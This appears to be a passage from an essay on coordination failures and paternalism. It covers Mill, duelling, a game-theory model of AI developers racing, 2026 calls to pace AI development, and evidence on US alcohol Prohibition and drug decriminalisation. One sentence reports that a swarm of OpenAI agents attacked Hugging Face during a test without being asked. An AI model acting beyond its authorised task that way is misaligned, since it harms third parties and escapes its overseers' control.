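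John Stuart Mill had described a similar trap in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). The book mostly argues against government interference in business, though Mill made an exception for laws meant "not to overrule the judgment of individuals respecting their own interest" but to put that judgement into effect. His example was a cut in the working day from ten hours to nine. He supposed that if everyone worked nine hours, a day's pay would stay about the same. A worker who cut his hours alone would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages. If nearly everyone else kept to nine hours, he would do best by working ten, since he would earn the old daily wage in nine hours plus another hour's pay.

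Mill would have let a few people do this. But he expected so many to choose the extra hour that the rest would soon have to work it too, and everyone would end up working ten hours for no more than they had earned before. Workers who wanted the shorter day might then get it only if the law bound all of them. Mill did not recommend such a law for Britain at the time.

A gentleman who refused a duel looked like a coward, even to people who disliked duelling, so men who opposed the practice could still feel they had to fight. Before Alexander Hamilton, the former US Treasury secretary, met Aaron Burr in 1804, he wrote that his religious and moral principles were strongly against duelling, but that refusing would probably end his usefulness in public life. Burr shot him, and he died the next day. New York had outlawed duelling, so the two men had crossed the Hudson to New Jersey, which had also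 outlawed it but prosecuted it less eagerly.

An ordinary ban on duelling did little to help a man like Hamilton, because backing out for fear of the police also looked cowardly. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has argued that barring duellists from public office was a better design, because a man could then decline honourably, on the ground that he owed the public his service. Officials in Kentucky still swear that they have not fought a duel.

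### Two developers and a rule

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose between racing to build the most powerful system and holding back to make it safer. In the table below, a higher number means a better outcome, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Economists, including Schelling, call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

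An enforced rule can solve the problem, but a promise to hold back can't, because each developer still gains 1 by breaking it. If a regulator reliably imposes a penalty worth *p* on a developer that races, racing is worth 4 − *p* against a rival that holds back and 1 − *p* against one that races. Any penalty greater than 1 therefore makes holding back the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the penalty has to be greater than 2. With a large enough penalty, neither developer races, so no penalty is imposed and both get 3. Each accepts a limit on itself in exchange for the same limit on its rival, which is what the hockey player wanted from the league.

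Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes manage without a regulator, because each can punish cheating by racing from then on. With these numbers, a developer that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the developer values each round less than a third as much as the one before. But a company that might win the race for good has no later rounds to worry about.

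The argument for a rule depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose that A enjoys competition, or is confident of winning, and values a mutual race at 3.5 instead of 1, while nothing changes for B. Without a rule, both still race, and A gets 3.5 while B gets 1. With a rule, both get 3. B gains 2, but A loses 0.5 and would vote against the rule. The total is higher with the rule, at 6 instead of 4.5, but A has no reason to accept a loss because B's gain is larger. With only two developers, there isn't a majority in favour of the rule either. The rule overrides A's judgement of its own interest, so supporters need a different justification from the one they could offer the hockey players.

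B might be able to buy A's agreement. If the numbers stand for money, any payment between 0.5 and 2 leaves both better off than the race would. If A refuses every offer, supporters of the rule could argue that A's racing harms B, but Mill did not think that losing a competition was a harm that justified interference. In *On Liberty* he wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society owes the losers no protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On this view, B could complain if a dangerous system escaped from A's laboratory, but not about lost customers. Supporters could also make the paternalistic argument that A has misjudged the danger and would be better off under the rule.

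The problem is much easier if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a lone winner would still fear losing control of its own system. A developer that expects its rival to hold back will then do the same. Each needs only reliable evidence that the other has stopped, so inspectors might be enough without penalties. The kind of rule developers need, and whether they would welcome one, therefore depends on what they want.

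### Punchers, brawlers and developers

Grill's contrast between three men who each want to hit another and two football supporters who both want to fight helps to show when overriding an unwilling developer is paternalistic. He counts only separating the supporters as paternalism, because they want the risk itself, whereas the three men merely accept it to get something else they want. The distinction does not depend on the number of people or on the fact that they object. Two men who would each put up with being punched for the chance to land a punch belong with the three.

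Most developers in a race resemble the punchers. A company that accepts the danger from its rival's system because it wants to win does not want the danger itself. Stopping each company protects the other. A company may be furious at having to stop, but on Grill's account nobody has treated it paternalistically.

AI differs from a fist fight because a developer may also be in danger from its own system. Grill assumes that the three men would not hurt themselves by throwing a punch, but if A's system escaped A's control, A's staff could be among its victims. Grill says that when the source of the harm is the person herself, others can normally protect her only by interfering with her, and that this is paternalism. So a rule that stops both developers protects A in two ways. Protecting A from B's system is not paternalistic toward A, but protecting A from its own system is paternalistic if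 A objects. The more a developer's danger comes from its own work, the less the coordination argument explains why anyone may stop it.

The AI equivalent of a brawler would be a developer who wanted the race partly because it was dangerous. Some duellists were like that, and thought that facing a pistol proved something about them. Hamilton is harder to classify, because his reputation also depended on facing the risk, but he seems to have wished that it didn't. Under Grill's test, a ban on duelling seems paternalistic toward the enthusiasts but not toward Hamilton, though the same law applied to both. Few people in the AI debate of 2026 described danger as part of the attraction. Nearly all of those who wanted to go fast either hoped for the benefits of advanced AI or feared that someone else would build it first.

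### What developers said in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in. The British peer Lord Hunt reported the remark in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and added that there was no sign of companies doing this by themselves.

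In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that companies expected to automate AI research soon, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the same term Schelling used, and reported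 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called pacing "in everyone's interest".

A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the full list, 533 signers were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. thezvi quotes an observer who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Most employees did not sign, perhaps because they disagreed, were busy or feared for their jobs. The list is good evidence that many senior people believed they were in a trap, but it can't show what a typical employee wanted.

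Some signers described the trap in almost the same way as the hockey player. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single actor was willing to stop alone, so they had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that competition favours whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. In December, thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* relayed a remark by the writer Ruxandra Teslo to a *New York Times* reporter that some people who create AI "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel unable to stop on their own. This account is secondhand, and Teslo did not say how many people feel this way.

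In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that his industry had to improve its models more slowly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He also warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to include authoritarian countries.

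Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to do likewise, and Elon Musk and Hassabis also backed a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft head Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and be controlled by more than a handful of companies.

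A company gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if the others did, as long as the others haven't. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. His criticism bears on the developers' sincerity, but it also supports the case for an enforced rule, since the table implies that a company will not slow down alone. OpenAI's temporary pauses in training that summer suggest that the companies had some room to act alone, so competition was probably not the whole explanation for their speed.

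### People who want the race

Others preferred to go fast even if everyone could agree to stop. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the table's terms, they raised the value of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and each side has an even chance if both race. The race is then worth 5 to each side, more than the 3 they would get by holding back. A government that believes this is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it prefers racing to a treaty that stops both sides. The calculation leaves out the chance that both sides lose control of what they build, and anyone who thinks that likely will value the race much less.

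The New Indian Express also describes a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model's variables are the gap between two racers, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on their values, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Increasing the winner's advantage shrinks the range of cases in which an agreement is rational the most. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not if its supply of chips falls. Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the newspaper's writer thinks he relied too much on that and too little on persuading China of the danger.

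China had its own reason to refuse. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Whatever its motives, the newspaper had a point about the payoffs. The table gives both developers a payoff of 3 when both hold back, but a rule that keeps everyone in their current position is worth more to the leader than to whoever is behind. Amodei promised a pace that would not sacrifice his companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

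Some people who favoured pacing also opposed stopping. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July statement, called it the first of its kind to seem reasonable, and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone in a coordination failure would call stopping infeasible, but calling it undesirable is a claim about its merits. Amodei supported that claim with the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger of letting authoritarian states develop it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

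So a rule has the developers' agreement only if it restrains them no more than they want. Hockey players who favoured helmets had not agreed to a ban on hockey. A speed limit on AI development might give Amodei and McCoy what they asked for, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would override their wishes as well as Trump's.

They also disagreed about who has to join. Schelling asked how many people must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had. For whaling, he thought the number who stay out probably matters more than the number who join, because if enough ships hunt without limit, no group that holds back will gain by it, however large. Dean Ball, another OpenAI signer, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown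 within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so any useful coalition has to include China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed.

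### The public is not a player

The coordination argument is only about whether the players would be better off. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Both would do better if both kept quiet, but most other people would rather they talked. Two petrol stations are in the same position when both would profit from higher prices but each does better by undercutting the other. An enforced agreement to keep prices high would help both stations at their customers' expense, which is why most countries prohibit such agreements.

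AI companies that agree to limit their progress come close to doing what this law prohibits. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, and he asked for exemptions from antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Altman replied that companies could begin the safety work without waiting for an exemption. An exemption would let companies make the table's bargain, but their willingness to sign is no evidence that anybody else should want it. Slower progress might spare the public a disaster, but it might also protect the leading companies from challengers or keep prices high.

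The companies' choice affects the public either way. If they race and lose control of a system, it could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the companies can't consent on their behalf. If they hold back, patients may wait longer for treatments. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, wrote that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Someone with such a disease might reasonably prefer the race, while a healthy parent of young children might reasonably prefer the pause. The table includes only A and B, so a regulator who consults only them won't learn what the patient or the parent wants.

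Several of the people calling for coordination acknowledged that developers should not make this decision alone. Wolfe wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress, and that this would be impossible unless the public and policymakers had much better information about what the labs were doing. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. But voters, unlike developers, are not in a race, so a law that slows AI development does not free them from one. It gives some voters the protection they want and denies others a product or cure they were hoping for. Supporters have to justify the law to the second group either by the harm the race would do to other people or by claiming to know what is good for that group.

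## Alcohol prohibition in the United States, 1920 to 1933

Americans who campaigned against alcohol argued both that drink ruined drinkers and that it harmed wives, children and workmates who had no say. They won a constitutional amendment that took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it with another amendment less than fourteen years later. The evidence on whether the ban worked is mixed, and parts of it favour the ban, though many people take the repeal as proof that such bans fail.

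### The law and the votes for it

The Eighteenth Amendment outlawed "the manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" as beverages, along with importing and exporting them, but not drinking them. The Senate approved it by 65 votes to 20 in August 1917, and the House approved a revised version by 282 to 128 that December. The thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states ratified it on 16 January 1919, and it came into force a year later.

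Congress still had to define "intoxicating", and did so in October 1919 in the National Prohibition Act, usually called the Volstead Act. The act set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol, which ruled out beer and light wine as well as spirits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023), people could still drink legally acquired alcohol at home, and licensed producers could supply alcohol for medicine and religious services. People who could afford to stock up before the ban began could keep drinking at home for years.

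It is unclear whether most Americans agreed to national prohibition. Thirty-one states had passed prohibition laws by 1918, but Dills and Miron (2003) note in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* that 52.1 percent of the population lived in the other seventeen. Many of the state laws were also mild. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. In most states women could not yet vote for the legislators who ratified the amendment, although middle-class women were among its keenest supporters. In *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), a British journal reported the complaint that Americans had been "dragooned by a law they had no voice in passing".

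*Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) describes voters who supported Prohibition but drank themselves. They saw nothing wrong with their own habits and thought it a good idea to control other people's. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, did not ask its members to give up alcohol. Grill worried about such supporters, whose consent to a restriction is really a wish to restrain somebody else. They had expected the law to close saloons but still allow drinking at respectable dinner tables, and the Volstead Act shocked them. It also shocked the brewers, who had assumed that beer of moderate strength would stay legal.

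### Mill on the Maine law

Americans had tried prohibition before on a smaller scale. Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851 and about a dozen states copied it, though several, including Maine, soon repealed their laws. In Britain, a society called the United Kingdom Alliance wanted a similar law, and Mill replied to the society in *On Liberty*.

The Alliance's secretary accepted that the state should leave thought and conscience alone, but he claimed a right to legislate whenever another person's "social act" invaded his "social rights". He argued that the drink trade did this by causing disorder that endangered him, by profiting from misery that his taxes had to relieve, and by surrounding him with temptation and weakening the society whose help he was entitled to.

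Mill answered that although selling drink is a social act, the law was aimed at drinking, which is not. He wrote that the state might as well forbid a man to drink wine as deliberately make it impossible for him to get any. He also attacked the idea of social rights, arguing that if each person has a right that nobody weaken the society around him, then everyone has a right that everyone else behave perfectly, and the smallest lapse is a reason for a law. Mill called this principle "monstrous" and thought it could justify any violation of liberty, leaving a person free to hold an unpopular opinion only as long as he never mentioned it.

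This reply answers the secretary's third complaint well, but it is weaker against his first, because someone beaten by a drunk needs no theory of social rights to object. Mill would, as usual, punish the harm and not the drinking, with one exception. A man convicted of violence while drunk would be penalized if he was later found drunk again. This rule spares peaceful drinkers, but it helps only after the man has hurt someone and a court has convicted him, and a nineteenth-century wife who depended on her husband's wages had little chance of getting a conviction.

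### For the drinker or for the family

Supporters in Congress said the amendment would protect Americans' health, safety and morals. Some of these reasons were plainly paternalistic. By 1901 every state required temperance lessons in its schools, and half of the country's school districts used a textbook that described liquor as an addictive poison. Addiction supports a soft paternalist argument for prohibition, since a person who can't stop drinking may not be choosing freely. That argument doesn't apply to the much larger number of drinkers who could stop but didn't want to.

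Other reasons concerned people other than the drinker. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned under the slogan "home protection", on behalf of wives and children whose husbands and fathers spent their wages on alcohol or came home violent. A drunk worker could also injure a coworker. Employers backed the ban too, and American Heritage's *Reflections Dry Season* says they hoped for a clear-eyed and efficient work force. That motive is neither paternalism nor protection from harm, because the employer is the one who gains.

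Levine and Reinarman, in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, say that the Prohibition movement was never a public health campaign against liver disease. They call its members utopian moralists who believed that ending the legal trade would solve the country's main social and economic problems. Blocker gives public health a larger role but agrees that most public argument was about what drink did to society, not to the individual. So the usual picture of Prohibition as a nanny state saving drinkers from themselves seems at most half right. Much of the case for it was the same as the Alliance secretary's, which Mill objected to because it sets no limit on what can be restricted, not because it is paternalistic.

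The Anti-Saloon League's leaders also expected habitual drinkers to die off eventually and their children to grow up without a taste for alcohol. The law would then mainly benefit people who never wanted to drink, and it would avoid the charge of paternalism because it would overrule nobody. But this plan depended on young people not acquiring the taste, and many college students in the 1920s did.

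### How much less people drank

Before 1920 and after 1933, tax records show roughly how much alcohol Americans bought. No such figures exist for the years between, so researchers infer drinking from its effects, such as deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. These reflect heavy drinking better than moderate drinking. Arrests also depend on police activity, and doctors may have been more reluctant to write "alcoholism" on a death certificate when alcohol was illegal.

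Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) used mortality, mental health and crime statistics to estimate how much people drank in those years. It found that consumption dropped at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to 60 or 70 percent. The severe recession of 1920 and 1921 may have caused some of the early drop, and Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* suggests that drinking recovered partly because people could again afford illegal liquor. Miron later became more doubtful about the law's effect, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that it was modest and might even have been an increase.

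Blocker is more favourable to the ban, partly because he thinks it changed drinking habits. His evidence is that Americans of drinking age bought about 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol each per year before Prohibition and 1.2 gallons just after repeal. The drop is suggestive, but the first legal year was also a year of mass unemployment, and bootleggers were still making sales that don't appear in tax records. Miron and Zwiebel think drinking was back near its old level within a decade of repeal. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Legalise it*, use sales figures and put the recovery as late as 1973.

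Cirrhosis deaths are the most carefully studied evidence of Prohibition's effects. Between 1920 and 1933 cirrhosis killed 7.3 Americans in every 100,000 each year, compared with an average of 11.5 in the rest of the century up to 1997. Several earlier writers had compared a year like 1915 with one like 1925 and credited Prohibition with a fall of almost half. Dills and Miron (2004) point out that the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before the ban began. State prohibition laws don't explain the early decline, since the steepest falls came in states without them, including New York and Pennsylvania.

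To estimate the effect of Prohibition, they modelled each state's cirrhosis death rate using the previous year's rate, state and federal alcohol laws, liquor taxes, income, and the age and sex of the population. They included the British cirrhosis rate as a proxy for changing attitudes to drink, because Britain had a temperance movement but no ban. They then simulated the 1920s without Prohibition. The actual death rate was on average 12.6 percent lower than the simulated one, and they summarise the effect as a 10 to 20 percent reduction. Individual versions of the model gave results ranging from an increase of about 21 percent to a fall of about 31 percent, so the summary understates the uncertainty.

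The verdict on Prohibition depends heavily on what caused the fall before 1920. Blocker attributes it to a culture and a legal climate that were both turning against drink, and Congress did close the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918 to save grain. If those measures count as part of Prohibition, its effect was much bigger. Dills and Miron doubt that the measures caused the fall, because Congress gave no money to enforce them and because there were other possible causes, including a collapse in immigration and the 1918 influenza, which killed many people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis. But they admit they can't rule it out.

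### Murder, poison and infant deaths

A ban on alcohol could raise or lower violence. Illegal dealers can't take each other to court, so some of them settle disputes with guns, but people who drink less also start fewer fights. Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, found that over the twentieth century the American murder rate rose when the government enforced its bans on alcohol and drugs more strictly. His evidence includes only one national ban on alcohol, so its effect is difficult to separate from those of other changes in the 1920s.

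Studies of individual states and cities allow more comparisons, and most of them don't support the popular idea that Prohibition drove up murder. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, looked at states that passed and repealed dry laws at different times and found that murder did not rise on average. She later wrote on the LSE USAPP blog (2014) that urbanisation and New Deal spending had driven homicide rates. Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, studied cities between 1911 and 1929. The rest of the state generally imposed these laws on cities that opposed them, so the laws were less likely to be a response to conditions in the city. Murders fell as soon as enforcement began, but after three years he could detect no effect. By contrast, Bodenhorn's *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* (2016) examines South Carolina, which replaced private liquor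 sellers with a state monopoly in 1893, and finds that homicide rose by 30 to 60 percent in the places that enforced the law more strictly. Strict enforcement against a thriving black market may well cause killings, but it's doubtful that Prohibition made the country as a whole much more violent.

Bad liquor killed people during Prohibition. In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2020), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning, fell by 11.6 percent in cities that legalised alcohol after 1933. The federal government was partly to blame, because it had made manufacturers add more methanol, which is poisonous, to industrial alcohol to deter people from drinking it, and some drank it anyway.

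After repeal, each county could usually decide whether to allow alcohol sales. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compares three groups of counties from 1933 to 1939: those that allowed alcohol, dry counties next to one that did, and dry counties with only dry neighbours. Repeal was associated with a 4.0 percent rise in infant mortality in the first group and a 4.7 percent rise in the second, where people could drive across the county line to buy alcohol. Together these increases amount to 26,960 infant deaths, or about 4,500 a year, more than the roughly 3,400 adult deaths a year that the same economists once thought repeal had prevented in cities.

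These numbers are uncertain. The 2017 draft by Jacks and colleagues put the infant deaths at 13,665, about half as many. Nobody recorded how much mothers drank, so the cause could also have been fathers who drank the household money or became violent. The method allows for lasting differences between counties, but not for everything else that might have changed in a county at about the time it went wet. Still, if the finding is even roughly right, Prohibition protected babies as well as drinkers, and Mill's rule lets the state prevent harm to third parties. The US Surgeon General first warned pregnant women about alcohol in 1981, so the lawmakers of 1917 can't have had this reason in mind. Husak's test judges a law by its best rationale, so on that test Prohibition looks less paternalistic than it did to the people who passed it. The finding doesn't change the result of Grill's test, which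 looks at the reasons people actually held.

### Repeal

Prohibition probably reduced drinking and liver disease, at least for a while, but it lost public support. An official commission quoted in *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* credited it with a substantial early fall in problem drinking, but said many Americans saw it as "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom". Hundreds of thousands of women, who had been widely expected to defend the ban, joined an organisation to end it. Alcohol prosecutions overloaded the courts. Blocker thinks all this would not have been enough to end Prohibition without the Great Depression, which made the jobs and tax revenue from a legal liquor trade hard to refuse. Alcohol taxes had brought the federal government nearly $500 million in 1919.

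Supporters had put the ban in the Constitution, where later majorities could not easily repeal it, and believed it was safe there. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had introduced the Eighteenth Amendment, said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Three years later Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment to repeal it, by 63 votes to 23 in the Senate and 289 to 121 in the House.

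Congress sent the Twenty-first Amendment to elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, the only time it has done so. This bypassed legislatures where rural dry districts had the most influence. Delegates generally ran as supporters or opponents of repeal, which made each election close to a referendum. In Utah the governor called the election in October 1933, and the state voted on 7 November. KSL's *21st Amendment turns 90* reports that about 60 percent backed repeal, although a coalition of religious leaders campaigned against it. The 21 delegates met on 5 December and made Utah the thirty-sixth state to ratify, which ended Prohibition that day.

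The repeal amendment left states free to keep liquor out. Many states let their counties decide, and about a tenth of counties still ban sales. Local choice overrules fewer people than a national rule, whether that rule bans alcohol or allows it. But as the infant deaths suggest, a dry county with a wet neighbour didn't really get the policy it had voted for.

### What carries over to AI

Opponents of an AI ban can cite Prohibition as a warning, but the reasons bans succeed or fail differ by product. Five features seem to matter most.

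| | Alcohol in the 1920s | Superintelligence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Thousands of firms, then countless households | A handful of leading companies |
| Cost and visibility of production | Cheap, and a kitchen was enough | Enormous cost, in large data centres |
| Consumer demand | Millions of habitual drinkers | No users yet, but strong interest from companies and governments |
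| Legal substitutes | Near beer, and some medicinal and sacramental alcohol | Existing AI systems, if the ban spares them |
| Effect of one violation | Harm to a few people | Possible harm to everyone |

Prohibition was extremely effective against producers that the government could see. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, and the number of wineries fell from 318 in 1914 to 27 in 1925. The government couldn't suppress small-scale production at home and in hidden stills. A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce, because nobody can build the most capable systems at home. Building them takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few firms can make, and as much electricity as a town uses. This advantage will last only as long as those requirements stay high, though, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance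 from less computing.

A ban also changes what people produce illegally. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, and *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that its price rose by more than 700 percent while the price of spirits rose by 270 percent. Dills and Miron point out that these figures ignore general inflation of roughly 75 percent, but they still suggest a shift from beer to whiskey. Cato says Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban, whereas Blocker says consumption of spirits never reached its old level. A law that limited AI by the size of the computer would create a similar incentive to build compact systems that do more with less computing power. Hidden developers would also have little reason to test their systems for safety, just as bootleggers had little reason to check for methanol.

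Demand is harder to compare. Prohibition took away something people had enjoyed for years. Nobody has used a superintelligence, so a ban would take away only the hope of its benefits, although that hope may be strong for someone who is sick. The pressure to break the ban would come mostly from companies and governments. Governments might want the system for themselves, whereas the US government in the 1920s had no wish to sell alcohol illegally.

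Existing AI systems would be a far better substitute for superintelligence than near beer was for beer. But brewers usually made near beer by brewing full-strength beer and removing the alcohol, so a legal brewery could make illegal beer by skipping the last step. Similarly, a company allowed to run powerful AI models but not to build a superintelligence could use the same staff and equipment for either, so inspectors would have to monitor its permitted work too.

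The last feature counts heavily against an AI ban. Prohibition could do a lot of good even while millions of people broke it, because stopping nine-tenths of the liquor would have prevented roughly nine-tenths of the drinking. But if five groups secretly tried to build a superintelligence and each had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one were enough for a catastrophe, a 90 percent detection rate would be far too low. A ban might still delay superintelligence, since a group in hiding would probably work more slowly than a company that could recruit openly.

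The political lessons of Prohibition transfer more directly than the technical ones, and one of them is about how a ban defines what it covers. Many people voted for Prohibition with saloons in mind, but the resulting law also covered beer with dinner. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could likewise find that it covers the AI tools they use at work, if lawmakers set the threshold too low. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that partial prohibitions have improved health without unacceptable social harm, which is a reason to keep a ban narrow.

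Preventing harm doesn't by itself keep a ban popular. In 1933 voters could see the speakeasies, the raids and the lost tax revenue, but not the babies Prohibition had saved, because nobody would try to count them for another eighty years. A ban on superintelligence would have a worse version of this problem, because nobody could ever count the people it had saved.

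## Bans on drugs and tobacco

Prohibition punished people who made or sold alcohol, but not those who drank it. Most twentieth-century drug laws also punished users, though Portugal and later Oregon stopped prosecuting them. Tobacco laws are getting stricter. New Zealand, the Maldives and the United Kingdom have each passed a law that bars shops from ever selling cigarettes to people born after a set date. A sales ban like this can restrict many people without punishing them. Some philosophers would ban cigarette sales to everyone.

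### Portugal's panels and Oregon's tickets

In the late 1990s about one in every hundred Portuguese people used heroin. In July 2001 Portugal decriminalized possession of up to roughly ten days' supply of any drug for personal use, though dealers still go to prison. Police confiscate the drugs and send the person to a panel of three, usually people with training in law, psychology or social work. The panel can impose a fine, but it suspends most cases. It can urge dependent users to accept treatment but can't force them to.

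Overdose deaths in Portugal fell from about 80 in 2001 to 16 in 2012, and new HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from more than 1,000 a year to 56. In 2010, the criminologists Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens found a modest fall in problem drug use, although more adults said they had ever tried a drug. Portugal had also greatly expanded methadone treatment and needle exchange, so the new law alone cannot be credited with these improvements. After 2012 the government cut spending on drug services and split up the agency that ran them. By 2021 overdose deaths were back to roughly 80, though the rate was still below the European average. The law on possession had hardly changed, which suggests that the services mattered at least as much as the law.

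Oregon copied the law but had less success with the treatment services. In November 2020, 58 percent of its voters approved Measure 110, which from February 2021 replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 fine. A user could cancel the fine by phoning a hotline for a health screening. Most people ignored their tickets because there was no penalty for doing so, and state auditors counted only about 120 calls in the hotline's first fifteen months. Much of the promised treatment money did not reach providers until the second year.

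Accidental opioid overdoses killed 280 people in Oregon in 2019 and 956 in 2022, and researchers disagree about whether Measure 110 contributed. Noah Spencer (2023) compared Oregon with a weighted average of other states whose death rates had previously tracked Oregon's. He estimated that the measure caused 182 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method and found no clear effect from Measure 110, or from the court ruling that struck down Washington's drug possession law.

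Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, probably explains much of the rise. It had spread through the eastern states years before it reached the West Coast. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) measured its spread by the share of police drug seizures that contained it, and found that fentanyl took over Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 began. Once they adjusted for this, the link between the measure and the deaths disappeared. The adjustment would be a mistake if decriminalisation had drawn fentanyl to Oregon, but the drug was spreading through the whole region at the time. A small effect in either direction remains possible.

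Many Oregonians complained about drug use in the street as well as deaths, and the legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024. It set a penalty of up to 180 days in jail while encouraging counties to offer treatment instead. Deaths later fell in Oregon, but they had been falling nationally since 2023.

Punishing drug users is a strange way to protect them, because jail and a criminal record that later loses them a job harm the people the law is supposed to help. A fine for not wearing a seat belt has the same defect, but the loss is small. The objection is weaker when the law is meant to protect other people. Someone who wants to jail users to keep needles out of playgrounds can accept the harm to users for the sake of others.

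### Bans by date of birth

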